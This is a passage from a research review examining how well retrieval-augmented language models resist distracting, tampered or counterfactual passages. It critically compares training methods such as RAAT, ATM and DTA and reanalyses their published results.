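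Sorting the answers within each question rules out the explanation that hard questions get longer answers. But the researchers did not control the lengths. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens when it ignores the distractor and 3,000 when the distractor misleads it. The longer answers will be less accurate, but cutting them short would not stop the distractor from misleading the model. To find out whether extra reasoning causes the errors, researchers would have to set the length, for example by giving the same model different token limits.

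Studies of vision-language models suggest that distractors can lower accuracy without making the reasoning longer. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), irrelevant text in the question lowered accuracy and lengthened the reasoning, whereas irrelevant objects in the image lowered accuracy with little change in length. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models generally mention distractors more often than their base models do, and more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Longer outputs have more room to mention anything, which may explain some of this difference.

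### RAGShaper: practice for search agents

*RAGShaper* starts from the problem that ordinary question sets contain few searches that go wrong, so an agent trained on them rarely sees how to recover. It creates such searches automatically. A curator agent picks a Wikipedia entity and explores outward from it, retrieving real documents and writing distractors along the way. There are four types of distractor:

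- A "doppelgänger" has the right topic but the wrong date or version, such as a company's 2025 financial report when the question concerns 2024.
- A "false shortcut" skips a step. If a virus causes fever and the fever causes weakness, the distractor discusses the virus and weakness directly and gets the link wrong or leaves it unclear.
- A "fragmented puzzle" spreads the answer over several documents, so that an agent that stops after one has only part of it.
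- A "subjective fallacy" is an opinion that contradicts the facts.

A language model then writes a question that requires the documents along one path of the exploration. A teacher agent, gpt-oss-120b, tries to answer it by searching, but isn't told that distractors have been planted. The first search always includes two results from the distractor collection. After a search with distractors, the next one has none, which gives the teacher a chance to recover. After a search without distractors, the next one includes them with a probability of one half. Over a long run, about a third of the searches contain distractors.

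The researchers keep only the runs in which the teacher's answer has an F1 above 0.9. They then use ordinary fine-tuning to train a Qwen3 reasoning model to reproduce the teacher's reasoning, queries and answer, but not the retrieved documents. The student can learn how the teacher checks a date or goes back after a dead end.

In the ablation, the researchers removed the distractors and trained on 4,500 clean runs. They also compared both versions with a model trained on 4,500 examples from human-written question sets:

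| Training of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average EM | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated questions without distractors | 33.8 | 51.6 |
| Human-written questions | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Generated questions with distractors | 48.8 | 59.8 |

The distractor version gains 15.0 points of EM over clean training but only 8.2 of F1. Many of the clean-trained model's answers must have overlapped with the reference without matching it exactly, so some of the EM gain may come from wording closer to the reference. Compared with human-written questions, the distractor version gains 6.5 points of EM and only 1.8 of F1.

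Removing the distractors in the ablation also changes the questions, because the curator selects the paths with the most documents, including distractors, and the question writer sees those documents. A cleaner test would give the teacher the same questions with and without planted distractors. The test searches contained no planted distractors, so the scores measure how well the agent answers questions with ordinary search results, not how much accuracy it loses when noise increases.

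Still, *RAGShaper* weakens the idea that fine-tuning is wrong for reasoning models. Its training data produced better results than human-written data in the same family of models that fine-tuning on NoisyInstruct damaged. This may be because RAGShaper's examples contain a reasoning model's full search for the answer.

Search agents can also fail by never reaching the evidence they need. *EchoSpec* tested three agents on collections in which several documents repeated the same false claim. The agents reached the primary evidence in 53–72% of runs with one such document, but in only 20–31% with eight, because the repeated claim filled the top results and the agents stopped searching early. They weighed the evidence well once they had it. Training would therefore need to teach them to keep searching, as well as to read noisy passages more carefully.

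*HyperEyes* (2026), an agent that searches with text and images, kept 90.6% accuracy with ten distractors for every genuine piece of evidence. The researchers added distractors only to the last round of search results, when the distractors could no longer redirect the search.

### Is Search-R1 unusually fragile?

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRIO*, divide the work of a search agent among three separately trained models. One writes queries, another judges whether the passages suffice, and the third answers. To test resistance to noise, they replaced one or three of the top five passages with passages ranked 998th to 1000th. The table gives EM for their system, for Search-R1, and for DRAG, in which agents without special training debate the evidence:

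| System | MuSiQue, clean | One replaced | Three replaced | Bamboogle, clean | One replaced | Three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 46.4 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| DRAG | 11.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| TRIO, 8B | 18.6 | 17.1 | 13.5 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 40.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning does not guarantee robustness and that Search-R1 is more sensitive to noise. The drops are too large to be chance, but they are weak evidence about reasoning agents in general, because Search-R1 is the only agent of its kind in the noise test. R1-Searcher, a similar system, appears only in the clean comparison.

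The replacement can also remove a gold passage, so the test mixes added noise with missing evidence. If a question needs two of the five passages, replacing three at random would leave both in place only 10% of the time. But missing evidence alone can't explain the gap between the systems, because TRIO kept almost three quarters of its MuSiQue score.

Search-R1's losses are also strangely uneven. Replacing one passage lowered its score by 3 points on MuSiQue but by 27 on Bamboogle. Its score of 1.4 might mean that unrelated passages misled it, or that it kept searching until it ran out of attempts. The EM scores don't show which happened.

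An answer-only reward does not by itself explain the fragility either. TRIO's answering model was also trained with GRPO on the quality and length of its final answer, yet TRIO held up well. But that model was trained on contexts of varying size and writes only a few words, whereas Search-R1 reasons at length and chooses its own searches. Running the same model with and without its reasoning, while keeping the gold passages, would show whether the reasoning itself makes it fragile.

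## Do the gains carry over to noise the model was not trained on?

Training against noise is most useful if it also protects a reader from noise that nobody foresaw. Jia and Liang's retrained system lost nearly all of its gain once they moved the added sentence and changed the fake answers, and search results vary in many more ways than that. A test can differ from a reader's training in at least five respects:

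- New questions: the test uses a question set that played no part in training, but the noise comes from the same recipe.
- A new writer: the noise is of the same kind but comes from a different model or method. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, trained a reader on false passages from GPT-3.5 and tested it on passages from GPT-4.
- A new kind of noise: for example, a reader that has trained only on unrelated and related noise meets counterfactual passages.
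- More or longer noise: the context contains more distractors than in training, or whole documents instead of paragraphs.
- No gold passage: the search fails, although it always succeeded in training. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, tested RAAT on such questions.

Success on one of these doesn't imply success on another. A reader that has learned to spot swapped names will do well on new questions with swapped names, but it may fail when a language model has written the whole passage.

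The table covers tests of readers that had some training against noise. A "yes" means the test differed from the reader's training in that respect.

| Reader and test | New questions | New writer | New kind | More or longer | No gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT on RAG-Bench | no | no | no | no | no |
| RetRobust on RAG-Bench's counterfactual passages | no | no | yes | no | no |
| RAAT on ATM's test lists | no | yes | no | yes | sometimes |
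| RAAT on three retrieved passages | no | no | no | yes | sometimes |
| ATM on PopQA | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| ATM on fabrications by larger models | no | yes | no | no | no |
| ATM with zero to nine fabrications | no | yes | no | share only | no |
| Amiraz and colleagues' Hard training on three other question sets | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Discriminator trained on GPT-3.5's passages, tested on GPT-4's | no | yes | no | no | no |

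The tests of RARE with hard distractors also used different questions from training but the same kind of noise, because Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to write the hard distractors for training and testing. Ding and colleagues also tested transfer between question sets.

### RAG-Bench as a test of transfer

Fang and colleagues tested RAAT on questions it had not seen, but the test used the same question sets and the same three methods of creating noise as training, and a gold passage was always present in both. RAAT's high score and the all-types baseline's score therefore show how well a reader handles the kinds of noise it was trained on.

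RetRobust's results on the same benchmark are more informative about transfer, because its training mixture has no deliberately counterfactual passages. Adding a counterfactual passage to the gold passage lowered its EM by 5.37 points, compared with 8.63 for the reader trained only on gold passages and 0.94 for the all-types baseline, which had trained on counterfactual passages. Training on other noise seems to give some protection against false passages, but much less than training on false passages does.

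RAG-Bench's false passages may also be unusually easy to recognise, because they are real passages with only the answer swapped. In a sample of passages altered by a similar method, Hong and colleagues found that the new name clashed with the surrounding text in 27.5% of them. In one example, the founder of Victoria's Secret became Patrick Denham, but his wife was still called Gaye Raymond. A model can learn to reject such a passage for being inconsistent, without judging whether the claim is true.

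Clashes between a false name and the surrounding text might help explain why counterfactual contexts lie so far from the others in RAAT's clustering plot. They probably don't explain all of RAAT's resistance to those contexts, because almost three quarters of the passages in the sample had no such clash. ChatGPT chose the false names for RAG-Bench, and they may fit the surrounding text better or worse than the random names Hong and colleagues used.

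A language model can avoid these clashes by rewriting the text around the false answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) likewise describes model-written evidence as more coherent than word-level edits. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 write a test set called MacNoise and found no clashes in a sample of it. They then trained a small reader together with a discriminator, a classifier that flags altered passages, and compared it with the same reader without the discriminator.

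On 256 questions from Natural Questions, the discriminator raised average EM by 4.7 points when both training and test used swapped names. When it was trained on GPT-3.5's passages and tested on GPT-4's, the gain was only 1.3 points, or about three questions, which could easily be chance. On TriviaQA, the gain with GPT-4's passages was 5.6 points. Hong and colleagues also trained discriminators on swapped names alone, on machine-written passages alone, and on both. They conclude that a reader must be trained on both types to handle both.

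### ATM on new questions and new writers

Zhu and colleagues tested ATM on PopQA, a question set absent from its training:

| Reader | Subspan EM | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATM, initial fine-tuning | 42.50 | 34.09 | 44.69 |
| ATM, round one | 51.42 | 42.06 | 54.05 |
| ATM, round two | 46.11 | 37.62 | 48.57 |
| ATM, round three | 48.92 | 40.15 | 52.13 |
| RetRobust, 13B | 48.34 | 37.69 | 50.76 |

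Every adversarial round beat the initial fine-tuning on PopQA, which was not used in training, so some of the gain carries over to new questions. But more rounds did not steadily help. EM rose by almost eight points in round one, fell by more than four in round two, and recovered about half of that loss in round three. Round two had the best Subspan EM on all three question sets used in training, so choosing a round by those scores would have selected the worst adversarial round for PopQA. On PopQA, round two trails RetRobust on all three measures, but RetRobust's reader has 13 billion parameters and ATM's has 7 billion, so this comparison doesn't show which training method is better.

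In another test, Zhu and colleagues changed the model that wrote the fabrications. The scores are Subspan EM:

| Questions | Writer of the fabrications | Initial fine-tuning | Round two | Round three | RetRobust, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Mixtral-8x7B | 49.73 | 57.73 | 56.06 | 50.46 |
| | Mixtral-8x22B | 51.52 | 55.92 | 57.51 | 58.56 |
| | Llama-3-70B | 43.32 | 48.21 | 49.20 | 52.29 |
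| TriviaQA | Mixtral-8x7B | 66.63 | 69.33 | 67.93 | 66.72 |
| | Mixtral-8x22B | 67.52 | 70.41 | 69.12 | 68.03 |
| | Llama-3-70B | 55.11 | 61.23 | 61.04 | 58.37 |

Adversarial training still helps when a different model writes the fabrications. With fabrications by Llama-3-70B, scores after round two were 4.89 points higher than after the initial fine-tuning on Natural Questions and 6.12 points higher on TriviaQA. This is the most demanding of the three tests, because the other two used Mixtral models, which come from the same company as Mistral-7B, the attacker in training. But ATM scored 7 to 10 points lower with Llama-3-70B's fabrications than with Mixtral-8x7B's.

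The ranking on Natural Questions also depends on which model wrote the fabrications. ATM led RetRobust by seven points on Mixtral-8x7B's fabrications but trailed it on the other two models'. On Llama-3-70B's fabrications, RetRobust reached 52.29 and ATM at most 49.20. RetRobust had not trained on fabrications at all, so its training on other noise may have transferred, or its larger model may read better. Training models of the same size with both methods would separate these explanations. On TriviaQA, the ATM models from the second and third training rounds led on all three sets of fabrications, despite being smaller than RetRobust's.

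Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of fabrications from zero to nine. ATM's scores fell more slowly than those of other readers as the number grew. But the list always had ten documents, so each added fabrication replaced a retrieved document, possibly a gold passage. The falling scores may therefore reflect lost evidence as well as added noise. The test also doesn't cover longer contexts.

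ATM's main test differed from RAAT's training much more than RAG-Bench did, with ten documents instead of two and not always a gold passage. In Subspan EM, RAAT only matched the reader from ATM's initial fine-tuning on Natural Questions and WebQ and trailed it by 2.64 points on TriviaQA, although it led by up to 2.8 points in EM. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RAAT because that reader had trained on lists of retrieved documents more like those in the test. Running the all-types baseline on the same test would show whether RAAT keeps its lead over that baseline on unfamiliar noise.

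### When there is no gold passage

Sun and colleagues tested RAAT and RetRobust on ordinary search results, with three passages per question. They sorted the questions by whether the untrained model knew the answer from memory and whether the passages contained it. For about a third of the questions, neither was the case. The table gives the share of correct answers when only one source had the answer, and the share of refusals when neither did:

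| Reader | Only memory has the answer | Only passages have the answer | Declined when neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 85.8% | 49.9% | 0% |
| RAAT | 76.3% | 61.7% | 0% |
| RAAT with DTA | 68.9% | 52.8% | 65.0% |
| RAAT with DTA, no refusal examples | 84.5% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B, untrained | 82.1% | 40.7% | 0% |
| RetRobust | 90.0% | 44.5% | 0% |

RAAT made the reader better at using gold passages but worse at answering without them. One would expect this if every training example included a gold passage. RetRobust's training mixture often lacks one, and its reader improved both with and without gold passages.

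RAAT's 9.5-point drop is not very precise. If the 3,000 test questions were a proportional sample, only about 220 had their answer in memory alone, so the drop amounts to about 20 questions. The selection also favours the untrained model, because Sun and colleagues chose these questions by what that model could answer. RetRobust improved despite the same disadvantage, so selection alone doesn't force a drop.

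Divide-Then-Align (DTA) trains the reader further with preference pairs. The preferred response is the correct answer when either the model's memory or the retrieved passages contain it, and "I don't know" when neither does. Without the refusal examples, this training brought RAAT's score on questions it could answer only from memory back to 84.5% and slightly improved its use of gold passages. RAAT's weakness without a gold passage therefore seems to come from its training data, and more varied examples can largely fix it.

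### Long documents and tampered evidence

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, separated the effect of a distractor's topic from the effect of length. They took 270 questions about 85 long documents and added two or four other documents to each source, every one 10 to 40 pages long. The related documents share the source's topic but lack the answer. The unrelated ones are related documents for other questions, which makes the two groups similar in length. A judge model scored the answers:

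| Model | Source only | + 2 unrelated | + 2 related | + 4 unrelated | + 4 related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

For gpt-5-mini, four related documents lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and four unrelated ones lowered it by 1.5. The gap between the two types was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled both context sizes. Gemini-3.5-flash's accuracy changed little, and grok-4.3's dropped clearly only with four related documents. These effects are small, and each score comes from a single run. The contexts with related documents were also 6 to 11% longer in characters, which may explain a little of the gap.

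Luo and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained reader, so it is unknown whether such training would help with long related documents. Their test inputs are too long for RAAT's published reader. The source documents alone have a median length of about 116,000 characters, or very roughly 29,000 tokens. Fang and colleagues trained the reader on inputs of at most 512 tokens, and its base model, Llama-2, accepts at most 4,096.

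Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, altered the retrieved evidence itself. After a search had fetched three passages, a program swapped names, changed numbers or inserted negations. The reader was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, with instructions to answer only from the passages. The fooled rate covers only the questions that the reader answered correctly from clean passages, and gives the share of those that it no longer answered correctly from altered ones:

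| Passages altered | Fooled | Repeated a false value | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

"Fooled" includes refusals, so a rate of 72.0% doesn't mean the reader believed the false text that often. The test has only 37 distinct questions, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The program could alter a passage only if it found something to change, so the mix of questions differs between rows.

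Altering every passage makes the task harder than RAG-Bench, because the reader has no true passage left to use. RAAT's training did not include this case. Fasolino did not test an adversarially trained reader, so whether RAAT or ATM would lower the fooled rate is unmeasured.

### What robust training can cost

The published losses on clean input from robust training are small. RAAT scored higher than the other fine-tuned readers when given only the gold passage. Hong and colleagues' discriminator changed EM on unaltered passages by less than one point. Amiraz and colleagues' 8B reader lost up to 3.9 points when a gold passage was present. However, all these tests use short factual questions, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers no other tasks.

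Needless refusals are a bigger problem when training also teaches the reader to decline. After DTA, 61.7% of the refusals by RAAT's reader were correct. The published rates imply that it declined about 21% of the questions whose answer was in its memory or the passages. But the share of those questions it answered correctly fell only from 70.2% to 63.7%, because it would have answered many of the declined ones wrongly anyway. The tendency to decline may not carry over to other documents. The DTA-RAAT reader never declined in Won and colleagues' tests, but many of those document sets contained a gold passage, and DTA trains the reader to answer when one is present.

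*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports a larger loss from Trust-Align, which trains models to decline whenever the retrieved documents lack the answer. Answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of this loss is intended, because the benchmark also accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align teaches a model to withhold. Instructions alone can also make a model decline questions it could answer. Fasolino's reader answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages, but declined every time when given three irrelevant passages and told to use only those.

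A robust reader might also ignore a true passage because it contradicts the model's memory. In RAAT's training, the counterfactual passage is always wrong, and the model may already have memorized the correct answer. It could then lower its loss by favoring whichever passage agrees with its memory. But if a new actor took over the role of Jason on General Hospital, a model that had learned to do this would reject an up-to-date cast list.

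The available evidence is somewhat reassuring. RAAT's reader used gold passages more often on questions that the untrained model could not answer from memory. But Sun and colleagues did not separate questions where the model remembered a wrong answer from those where it remembered nothing. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) found only a mild conflict in models turning structured data into text. The main judge model rated their output 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the data were counterfactual, although another judge's ratings showed an effect three to four times as large.

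Neither result shows how an adversarially trained reader handles facts that have changed. A suitable test would use questions whose answers changed after the model's original training, and would give the reader the new passage first alone and then beside an outdated one.

### Leaving out one kind of noise

To measure transfer to a new kind of noise, researchers could train three versions of RAAT, each without one of its three kinds. They would replace the missing passage with a second passage of one of the remaining kinds, so that every question still had four contexts. They would train three versions of the all-types baseline in the same way, along with the full version of each method and a reader trained only on gold passages. Three runs of each of the nine readers would show how much the scores vary by chance.

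For noise of kind $k$, let $D$ be the drop in EM when that noise joins the gold passage. The share of the protection that transfers is

$$T_k = \frac{D_{\text{gold}} - D_{\text{without }k}}{D_{\text{gold}} - D_{\text{all}}}$$

where the subscripts name the training: gold passages only, every kind except $k$, or every kind. A value of 1 means that training on the other kinds protects the reader as well as training on $k$ itself, and 0 means that nothing transfers.

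For counterfactual noise, Fang and colleagues' scores give a rough ratio of $(8.63 - 5.37)/(8.63 - 0.94) \approx 0.42$, with RetRobust standing in for the reader that never trained on it. A proper experiment could give a quite different value, because RetRobust also had fewer training examples and often no gold passage. For unrelated noise, the drops themselves would be more useful than the ratio, because the gold-only reader lost just 1.30 points and dividing by such a small difference would magnify chance variation.

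Comparing RAAT with the all-types baseline on a kind of noise left out of training would show whether choosing the worst context teaches the model anything beyond familiarity with the training noise. Related and counterfactual passages are both on the question's topic, so training on one may prepare the model for the other. A harder test would leave out both and train only on unrelated noise. The counterfactual test should include passages written by a language model as well as passages with swapped names, because a model could handle swapped names by spotting inconsistencies in the text.

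## Do stronger models still need this training?

RAAT and ATM both trained Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023. A newer model may already resist the noise this training targets, in which case the extra computation would gain little. Ding and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training older and newer reader models with simple and complex methods. They conclude that the gains from complex training shrink dramatically as models become more powerful.

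### Simple and complex training compared

Ding and colleagues trained and tested a separate reader on each of four question sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQ and HotpotQA. Contriever, which compares vectors as DPR does, retrieved 20 Wikipedia passages for each question. In the test, the reader received the top five. In training, the simple methods gave it one passage per question:

- Top-ranked: the first search result, whether or not it contains the answer.
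- Random: any of the question's own search results, so it may well be a gold passage.
- Gold: the most relevant passage with the answer, or the top-ranked one if none of the 20 contains it.
- Filtered gold: the same, but without the questions that have no gold passage.
- Unrelated: a passage retrieved for another question.
- RetRobust: a mixture of top-ranked, low-ranked and unrelated passages.

The complex methods were RAAT and the variance penalty. Their description of RAAT includes the worst-case loss and the gap penalty but not the classification loss, so they may have tested only part of the method. The table gives EM averaged over the four question sets:

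| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
| Filtered gold | 35.62 | 41.36 | 36.23 | 38.36 |
| Gold | 39.34 | 46.01 | 38.68 | 40.75 |
| Unrelated | 39.82 | 45.87 | 38.27 | 39.72 |
| Random | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
| Top-ranked | 41.66 | 49.15 | 39.33 | 41.16 |
| RetRobust | 40.74 | 47.82 | 40.04 | 41.30 |
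| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 | – | – |
| Variance penalty | 46.72 | 46.86 | 37.73 | 40.56 |

Every kind of training helped every model, so the results don't show that newer models can do without fine-tuning. But some of the improvement comes from learning the answer format. Untrained Llama-2 scored zero EM on WebQ with an F1 of 13.08, which suggests that it wrote full sentences when the reference answer was a name. Ding and colleagues interpret Llama-2's improvement after training as resistance to noise, but they did not test any reader on clean passages, so we can't tell from their scores whether the readers became more resistant to noise or better at answering questions in general.

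RAAT did not beat top-ranked training on average, even with Llama-2, the model it was designed on. The margin is small and depends on WebQ, which has only 278 test questions but counts as much in the average as sets with more than 7,000. RAAT answered 14 fewer WebQ questions correctly than top-ranked training did. Without WebQ, RAAT averages 41.96 and top-ranked training 41.63, although RAAT still trails in F1. The result is clearer with Llama-3, where RAAT scored below top-ranked training on all four sets.

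The variance penalty did help Llama-2, beating top-ranked training by 5.06 points on average and by 2.68 with WebQ excluded. Part of this lead may come from extra training data, because the penalty uses several contexts for each question and the simple methods use one. Training on the same contexts without the penalty would separate the two effects, as the all-types baseline did for RAAT.

With the penalty, Llama-2 and Llama-3 also get surprisingly similar EM scores, which differ by less than one point on every question set and are both 53.96 on WebQ. With every other method, Llama-3 averages at least 3.6 points more than Llama-2. The penalty might remove most of the difference between the models, or one of the rows might contain an error. The Llama-2 result is worth replicating because Llama-2 is the only model for which the penalty beat top-ranked training.

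### What the shrinking gap measures

Ding and colleagues summarise each model by how far the best training method exceeds the worst, as a percentage of the worst score. The printed gaps don't all include the same methods. For the two Qwen models they include filtered gold, but for Llama-3 they don't, and the printed average for Llama-2 matches neither choice. The table recomputes the gaps from the average scores:

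| Best-to-worst gap in average EM | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 15.95% | 10.92% | 10.52% | 7.64% |
| All training methods | 31.2% | 18.8% | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| Without filtered gold | 18.8% | 10.9% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Simple methods only, without filtered gold | 5.9% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

When the comparison includes the complex methods, the gap between the best and worst methods is smaller for the newer model in each family. But a large gap can come from one unusually good method or one unusually bad one. For Llama-2, gold training did worst and the variance penalty did best, so the 18.8% gap measures a benefit of complex training. Llama-3's 10.9% gap measures how much RAAT hurt, because RAAT did worst and top-ranked training did best.

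Among the simple methods alone, the average gap grows slightly for Llama and shrinks slightly for Qwen, so these results don't support a general claim that the choice of training passages matters less for newer models.

A more direct measure is how much the variance penalty changes the score relative to top-ranked training. The change is +5.06 points for Llama-2, −2.29 for Llama-3, −1.60 for Qwen1.5 and −0.60 for Qwen2.5. The penalty helped only Llama-2, the weakest of the four models. But it hurt Qwen2.5 less than the older Qwen1.5, so its value does not decline steadily as models improve.

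The paper opens with an example from TriviaQA, where the gap among four simple methods falls from 14.65% for Llama-2 to 4.36% for Llama-3. But Llama-2's training on TriviaQA seems to have gone wrong. With random passages, it scored 52.72 on TriviaQA after training on TriviaQA and 60.42 after training on HotpotQA. If both models train on HotpotQA instead, the gap on TriviaQA is 3.1% for Llama-2 and 2.4% for Llama-3, so most of the decline disappears.

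### Random passages and model size

Training on random passages beat training on gold ones for three of the four models in the main comparison, and the two nearly tied for the fourth, Qwen2.5. This is plausible because the test contexts are ordinary search results, which a random search result resembles more than a hand-picked gold passage does. Akimoto and colleagues likewise found that a reader model does best when its training contexts have the same quality as its test contexts.

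Ding and colleagues then compared the two kinds of passage over a wide range of sizes. The table gives EM with random passages minus EM with gold passages:

| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −1.01 | −3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.20 | −0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.11 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.03 | +0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.27 | +1.66 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.85 | +2.35 |
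| Llama-3-8B | +0.46 | +2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.13 | +0.80 |
| Llama-2-70B | +0.63 | +1.16 |
| Llama-3-70B | −0.74 | −1.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.02 | +1.09 |

Gold passages mostly help the models with up to 3 billion parameters, and random ones usually help the larger models. Small models may need clean examples before they can learn to take an answer from a passage. But several of these differences are smaller than about 0.7 points, and a difference of that size could come from the choice of questions alone if two models' results differ on a tenth of the questions.

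Llama-3-70B, the highest-scoring model in the comparison, is an exception and gets a higher EM when trained with gold passages. Compared with gold passages, training with random passages gives it an F1 0.56 points higher on HotpotQA and the same F1 on Natural Questions. Llama-2-70B's score on Natural Questions may be unreliable, because the paper reports identical EM and F1 for random and top-ranked training.

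RetRobust doesn't become less useful as Llama-2 models get larger either. Averaged over these two sets, it trails top-ranked training by 1.48 points at 7 billion parameters and leads it by 0.94 at 70 billion. The two methods score nearly the same with Llama-3 at 70 billion and differ little with Qwen2.5 at 7 or 72 billion.

More random passages did not always help. When Ding and colleagues trained Llama-3 with a single random passage per example, it averaged 48.30, compared with 47.01 for three random passages and 45.51 for three gold ones. Training only on unrelated passages gave 45.87, close to the 46.01 from gold ones. That model never saw a useful passage in training, so it apparently either still used the passages in the test or answered more often from memory. Ding and colleagues trained at a low learning rate, which may have limited how much the choice of passages could change the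 way a model reads.

The experiments used RAAT and the variance penalty only on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The evidence that adversarial losses become less useful as models get stronger therefore comes from comparing model generations. Llama-3-8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B, but Meta trained it on different data.

### Testing the proposed explanations

Ding and colleagues offer three reasons why stronger models might need less robust training. The first is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer, and compared correct answers with wrong ones. This shows how well confidence separates the two groups, which is useful but isn't calibration. The table gives the difference in points on HotpotQA:

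| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Gold | 9.5 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| Random | 11.9 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| Variance penalty | 12.5 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 15.8 |

Untrained Llama-3 separates correct from wrong answers better than untrained Llama-2, as the explanation predicts. But Llama-2's EM on HotpotQA was only 3.3%, so the "wrong" group probably includes many answers that gave the right name with extra words. The Qwen models don't fit the prediction, because the newer one separates the groups slightly less well on all four question sets. The penalty also helps Llama-3 more than Llama-2, improving on random training by 2.3 points rather than 0.5.

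Untrained Llama-3 is also far from calibrated. Its average confidence on HotpotQA is about 93%, while its EM is 23%. This comparison exaggerates the miscalibration, because EM rejects some correct answers and a long answer is less probable than its average token. But *NAACL* (2026) found that models' stated confidence also differed from their accuracy, by more than 40 percentage points on average across four datasets. Irrelevant and counterfactual passages made the miscalibration worse, and fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples reduced it.

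Another proposed explanation is that stronger models generalize well even after simple training. Ding and colleagues trained readers on HotpotQA and tested them on the other three sets. Average EM on those sets was:

| Training on HotpotQA | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 39.80 | 41.45 |
| Random | 40.69 | 41.59 |
| Top-ranked | 40.75 | 42.23 |
| RetRobust | 40.41 | 42.44 |
| Variance penalty | 40.55 | 42.30 |

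Simple training transfers as well as the variance penalty for both models. On HotpotQA itself, the penalty gave Llama-2 a 2.62-point advantage over top-ranked training, but the advantage disappeared on the new sets. The explanation requires this result only for the stronger model, so finding it in the weak model too strengthens the argument against the penalty. The result provides little evidence about unfamiliar noise, because the retriever, the document collection and the number of test passages stayed the same.

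The final explanation concerns attention. Ding and colleagues plotted a reader's attention to each of five passages for one question. After simple or complex training, attention in the middle layers was concentrated on the gold passage. The untrained model did not focus on that passage and answered wrongly. One question isn't enough to establish this pattern, and the gold passage came first, a position that language models tend to attend to anyway. The plot also compares trained readers with untrained ones, so it doesn't explain a difference between weak and strong models.

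### Why newer tests still find large losses

In NoisyBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 38% of its average score with hard distractors, although it is much stronger than anything Ding and colleagues tested. This seems to contradict the idea that powerful models are naturally robust, but the two studies made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared the same model with and without noise, whereas Ding and colleagues compared training methods on the same search results. Suppose a model scores 75 on clean passages, and on noisy ones scores 49 after simple training and 48 after complex training. Complex training is then no better than simple training, even though noise still lowers the model's score by at least 26 points.

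The kind of noise matters too. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on 1,500 questions with ordinary Wikipedia results and found them surprisingly robust. Recent models also did only slightly worse in the MUDDLE tests when related documents were added to the source. Strong models may handle ordinary search errors well but still fail on text written for the particular question, like most of NoisyBench's hard distractors.

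A later version of Ding and colleagues' paper reportedly includes a test closer to this case. According to a summary of Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training*, the gap between the best and worst training methods on RAGuard, a set of political claims with conflicting evidence, was 21.45% for Llama-2-7B and 1.92% for Llama-3-8B. The smaller gap means the methods performed about equally well on Llama-3-8B, but they could all have performed poorly.

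The tasks also differ. Ding and colleagues asked only for short factual answers, and nobody appears to have tested RAAT or the variance penalty on NoisyBench's other tasks, such as tool use.

Larger models tend to be more robust before any special training, but the benefit levels off. Lee and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Distractors generally hurt the larger models less, but the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically. *RARE* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to Lee and colleagues' reward of the same name, found a similar trend with clear exceptions. Qwen3-32B was less robust than Qwen3-14B, and Qwen3-8B was more robust than Llama-3.1-70B. A model's family and training can therefore matter more than a ninefold difference in size.

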